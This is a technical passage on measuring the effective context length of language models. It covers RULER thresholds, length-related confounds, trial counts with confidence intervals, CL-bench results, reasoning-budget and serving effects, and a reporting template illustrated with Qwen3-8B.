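The same six scores can give an effective context length of 16K, 32K or 128K, depending on the threshold. Any of these is legitimate if the threshold is reported with it, but half the short-context score can be too lenient a threshold because a model may reach it without using the text at all. Hsieh and colleagues found that as they added distracting paragraphs, Yi-34B's question-answering score approached what it got with no context. The threshold should be well above the model's score on the same questions without any context.

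A model's score can also cross the threshold more than once as length increases. On variable tracking, a LongLoRA model scored 73.1% at 16K, 56.0% at 32K and 69.2% at 64K, against a threshold of 58.8%. RULER's table lists its effective length as 64K, even though it failed at 32K. The formula above gives 16K because it also requires a pass at every shorter length.

### Other things that change with length

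A score can fall as texts get longer for reasons unrelated to length. *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (Wang, Min and Zou, 2026) used every text at its natural length to avoid the side effects of cutting or padding. It tested Qwen2.5-7B on 500 samples from SQuAD, which asks about short passages, and 500 from NarrativeQA, which asks about long stories. The paper reports that the SQuAD samples fill 5 to 10% of the model's 128K window and the NarrativeQA samples 20 to 95%. The task therefore changes along with the length.

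The average F1 score fell from 0.556 at 40% of the window to 0.302 at 50%, and stayed low after that. The switch of dataset can't have caused this drop, because the texts at both lengths come from NarrativeQA. But the switch does weaken the claim that performance is stable up to 40%, because the scores in that range come from different datasets. The stories and questions at 50% also differ from those at 40%.

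Some of the measurements are hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues give the average SQuAD sample as about 1,000 tokens, less than 1% of the window. They counted tokens with tiktoken, OpenAI's tokenizer library, and Qwen's own tokenizer may divide the same text differently. They also report a lowest F1 of 0.512 and a highest of 0.598 for all texts up to 40% of the window. Their scoring gives any answer that contains the reference answer an F1 of 1, so these figures must be averages over groups of texts. We can therefore learn little from the very large effect size (Cohen's *d* of 8.2) about how much individual answers vary.

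They advise keeping contexts below 40% of the window. That is a sensible precaution for Qwen2.5-7B on long stories, but there is no reason to expect the same percentage for other models and tasks. They attribute the drop partly to attention spreading out, but leave the attention measurements that could test this to future work.

**Padding and truncation.** A test can keep one question and its evidence and add other text until the prompt reaches the desired length, instead of using texts at their natural lengths. This keeps the question constant, but the choice of padding can affect the score. When Hsieh and colleagues filled the whole haystack with needles similar to the right one, Yi-34B lost about 40 points at 256K tokens. This is what one would expect from dilution, since similar needles compete closely with the right one. Repeated filler sentences add few such competitors, so a score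 measured with them probably overstates how well a model would do on a folder of similar contracts.

Truncating a long text can remove the evidence needed to answer the question. The model then fails at the short length because that evidence is missing. Anyone who truncates has to check that every shortened prompt still contains the evidence.

**Position of the evidence.** If the evidence always lies halfway through the prompt and the question comes at the end, the distance between them grows with prompt length, from about 4K tokens in an 8K prompt to 64K in a 128K prompt. A falling score could then be due to either the length or the distance. Two series of prompts can separate these effects, one with the extra text before the evidence and one with it between the evidence and the question. RULER reports one score per length without breaking it down by position, which Hsieh and colleagues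 list as a limitation.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* describes a test that failed for this reason. Qwen3-8B found all the needles in 25% of trials with four needles and in 85% with eight, although finding more needles should be harder. With eight needles, the program that placed them had put more of them near the end of the prompt. After the positions were fixed, the model found all four needles in every trial up to 28K tokens.

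**Shared words.** "Where is the spare key?" repeats "spare" and "key" from "The spare key is in the blue drawer", so a head that matches identical tokens can find the sentence. "Where should a guest look after getting locked out?" has the same answer but repeats neither word. NoLiMa uses questions like this, which have little literal overlap with the evidence. Hsieh and colleagues found that models did worse on real questions, which match their paragraphs only loosely, than on needle tasks, where the needle's key appears word for word in the question.

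**Examples in the prompt.** For some tasks, RULER's prompts begin with a solved example. At 128K tokens, more than 80% of Yi-34B's output on one word-counting task was copied from the answer in that example. The low score is accurate, but it doesn't show that the model tried to count and lost track.

### How many trials a rating needs

The Qwen3 tests in *Inference for Reasoning Models* used 30 trials per length and greedy decoding. The table gives the number of correct trials.

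| Context | 8B, four needles | 8B, common words | 8B, six-step tracking | 14B, six-step tracking | 32B, six-step tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2K | 30 | 29 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 16K | 30 | 29 | 9 | 30 | 30 |
| 28K | 30 | 27 | 10 | 30 | 30 |

The tracking task resembles the one in RULER. Qwen3-8B finds every needle at a length where it gets fewer than a third of the tracking trials right, so a needle test would overstate how much context it can use for tracking. The two larger models show no decline.

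The book omits the 8K tracking result for the 8B model because its records of that run disagreed, so it reports the model's effective length as a range, between 2K and 16K at a passing threshold of 85%. For the other two models it gives "at least 28K", since neither failed at any length. Reporting a range is good practice even when no result is missing, because a model that passes at 16K and fails at 32K could have its limit anywhere in between, which reporting "16K" would hide.

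Thirty correct answers out of 30 also don't establish a success rate of 100%. The lower end of the exact 95% interval is the rate *p* at which a perfect run would happen only 2.5% of the time:

$$p^{30} = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.025^{1/30} \approx 0.884$$

A model that fails more than one trial in nine could still pass 30 out of 30. That result is enough for a threshold of 85%, but a perfect run would need 36 trials for a threshold of 90%, 72 for 95% and 368 for 99%.

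The rule can include the interval, so that a length passes if the whole interval lies above the threshold, fails if the whole interval lies below it, and is otherwise undecided.

| Correct out of 30 | Exact 95% interval | At a bar of 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 88–100% | Pass |
| 29 | 83–99.9% | Undecided |
| 27 | 73–98% | Undecided |
| 10 | 17–53% | Fail |
| 9 | 15–49% | Fail |

By this rule, the 8B model's decline on tracking is clear, but its common-words score is undecided at all three lengths. With 30 trials, a single error prevents a clear pass at 85%. The intervals also assume that the trials are independent and typical of the task. Results from 30 prompts generated from one template are weak evidence of how the model would perform on prompts with different wording.

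Using the same questions at every length makes differences easier to detect. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends comparing two systems item by item because the matched differences are less uncertain, and the same reasoning applies to two lengths. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly at 8K and 82 at 32K. With different questions at each length, the 8-point drop would have a standard error of 4.9 points and could easily be chance. With the same questions, if ten answers changed from right to wrong and two from wrong to right, the standard error would be 3.4 points.

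### CL-bench and reasoning effort

In RULER, the model must find, follow or count something in the text. CL-bench, by Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), requires the model to learn something from the text and apply it. For example, one context describes the legal system of an invented country, and the model has to decide cases under it. Experts wrote 500 contexts with 1,899 tasks. Without the context, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so prior knowledge contributes almost nothing.

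Ten leading models of late 2025 solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best of them, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. These figures are low partly because each task has about 17 yes-or-no criteria, and an answer must meet them all to count as correct. A model with a 92% chance of meeting each of 17 criteria, independently of the others, would solve only 24% of the tasks. Under RULER's threshold of 85.6%, all ten models would have an effective context length below the shortest length tested, so a threshold from one test can't simply be applied to another.

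All the models for which Dou and colleagues discuss length did worse on longer inputs. Claude Opus 4.5 declined the most: its solving rate was more than 20 points lower on inputs above 120K tokens than on those below 15K. But the benchmark's statistics list its longest input as 65.0K tokens, so it is unclear how Dou and colleagues measured length for the group above 120K. The tasks also differ between short and long contexts, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one between SQuAD and NarrativeQA.

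GPT-5.1 solved 21.2% of the tasks at low reasoning effort and 23.7% at high effort. GPT-5.2 gained little or nothing from more reasoning on several kinds of task, and got worse on some. Performance declined with context length at both levels of effort, so more reasoning didn't remove the effect of a long context in this test. These models date from late 2025, and the result may not hold for later ones.

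When a model reasons before answering, a limit on how many tokens it may write can also distort a length curve. *Inference for Reasoning Models* reports that Qwen3-8B scored 51.55% on GSM8K, whose problems are short, with a limit of 256 tokens, and that 59.2% of its answers were cut off. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it scored 93.18%. If a model writes more when it has more to read, a fixed limit will cut off more answers at long contexts, and the lost points will look like an effect of context length. Asking for brevity in the prompt may not prevent this, because the same model used 433 tokens on average when asked to reason in 256. A report should give the limit, the number of tokens the model actually wrote at each context length, and the share of answers cut off.

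The scoring program also affects measured accuracy. Three rules for extracting the final number from the same set of GSM8K answers gave accuracies from 54.59% to 90.37%. If a model formats its answers less consistently in long contexts, a strict rule will make this look like a loss of ability.

### Scores for current models

The newest models score close to 100% on simple retrieval. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI announced in September 2026, scored 100% on the company's eight-needle benchmark at 256K to 512K tokens and 96.3% at 512K to 1M, according to the software developer Simon Willison. Both scores would pass RULER's threshold.

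Scores have changed a lot within 2026. AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context* relays earlier results on the eight-needle MRCR v2, which is probably the same test. At 1M tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3%, GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 25.9%. Conclusions about long-context retrieval based on models from the first half of the year are therefore already out of date.

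Independent confirmation is harder to find. LLM Stats' *MRCR v2 (8-needle)* lists results for eight models, all reported by the developers and none verified. It gives Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 93.0%, compared with the 78.3% reported above. Both scores may be correct if they refer to different lengths, but the page gives no length for the 93.0%, so that score can't support any claim about effective context. Opper's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a score of 81% under independent benchmarks, labelled only "long-context reasoning". A harder task could explain why this score is somewhat below the retrieval results, but the label doesn't identify the task or the lengths.

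A model's context window can be larger than the longest prompt it accepts. Artificial Analysis gives GPT-6 Astra's window as 1M tokens. LLM Reference's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input because the rest is reserved for output.

The software around a model can change a result more than the model's context length does. Willison notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with the default test software and 99.9% with OpenAI's own, which keeps the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. After compaction the model no longer reads the full history, so a good score on a million-token task may reflect how well the software summarises. Users may want such a system, but its score doesn't measure the model's effective context length.

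Smaller differences in how models are served can also affect a comparison. In *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs*, Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues (2026) ran most models with one inference program, one model with another, and GPT-5 nano through Microsoft's Azure service. Azure's content filter blocked some prompts across the evaluation, and the test software skipped them. If a filter blocks more long prompts than short ones, the remaining sample changes with length. They also report that EngGPT2 did best among the Italian models on RULER at 32K. Three of its four rivals have windows of 16K or less, so its lead may be due more to their shorter windows than to how well it uses its own.

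Memory can further limit the usable context, regardless of the model's ability. *Inference for Reasoning Models* first tried to run Qwen3-32B with a 32K limit, but the server failed to start because it had memory for only about 12,200 tokens. With a 30K limit and a larger share of the GPU's memory, the same model ran and answered every tracking trial correctly at 28K, more than twice the length that fit in the first configuration. Cache eviction can also shorten the usable context without producing an error message.

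### A reporting template

A report of effective context length needs enough detail for readers to repeat the measurement and judge whether it applies to their own use. The last column of this template describes Qwen3-8B on six-step tracking, with intervals calculated from the published counts.

| Field | What to state | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Task | What the model has to do with the text | Follow six linked variable assignments |
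| Metric | Scoring and extraction rule | Share of trials correct; strict match after an answer marker |
| Bar | Required score, and whether it is fixed or relative | 85%, fixed |
| Lengths tested | Every length, including omitted results | About 2K, 16K and 28K; 8K omitted because records disagreed |
| Trials | Number per length, and number correct | 30 per length; 30, 9 and 10 correct |
| Interval | Uncertainty at each length | 88–100%, 15–49%, 17–53% |
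| Evidence position | Place in the prompt and distance from the question | Distributed through the context |
| Tokenizer | The one used to count the lengths | Not given with the result |
| Decoding settings | Temperature, top-k, top-p, penalties | Greedy |
| Reasoning budget | Mode, output limit, tokens used, share cut off | Not given with the result |
| Serving configuration | Software, number format, cache settings, compaction | vLLM 0.11 |
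| Effective context length | Longest pass and first fail | Between 2K and 16K |

The bracket of 2K to 16K is well supported for this setup, because the interval at 2K lies entirely above the threshold and the one at 16K entirely below it. The most serious gap is that the reasoning budget isn't reported. Qwen3 models can answer directly or reason first, and a model that writes down each variable as it finds it has a much easier task than one that must answer at once. Until someone runs the test in both modes, the result from one shouldn't be used to predict how Qwen3-8B handles a 16K document in the other.
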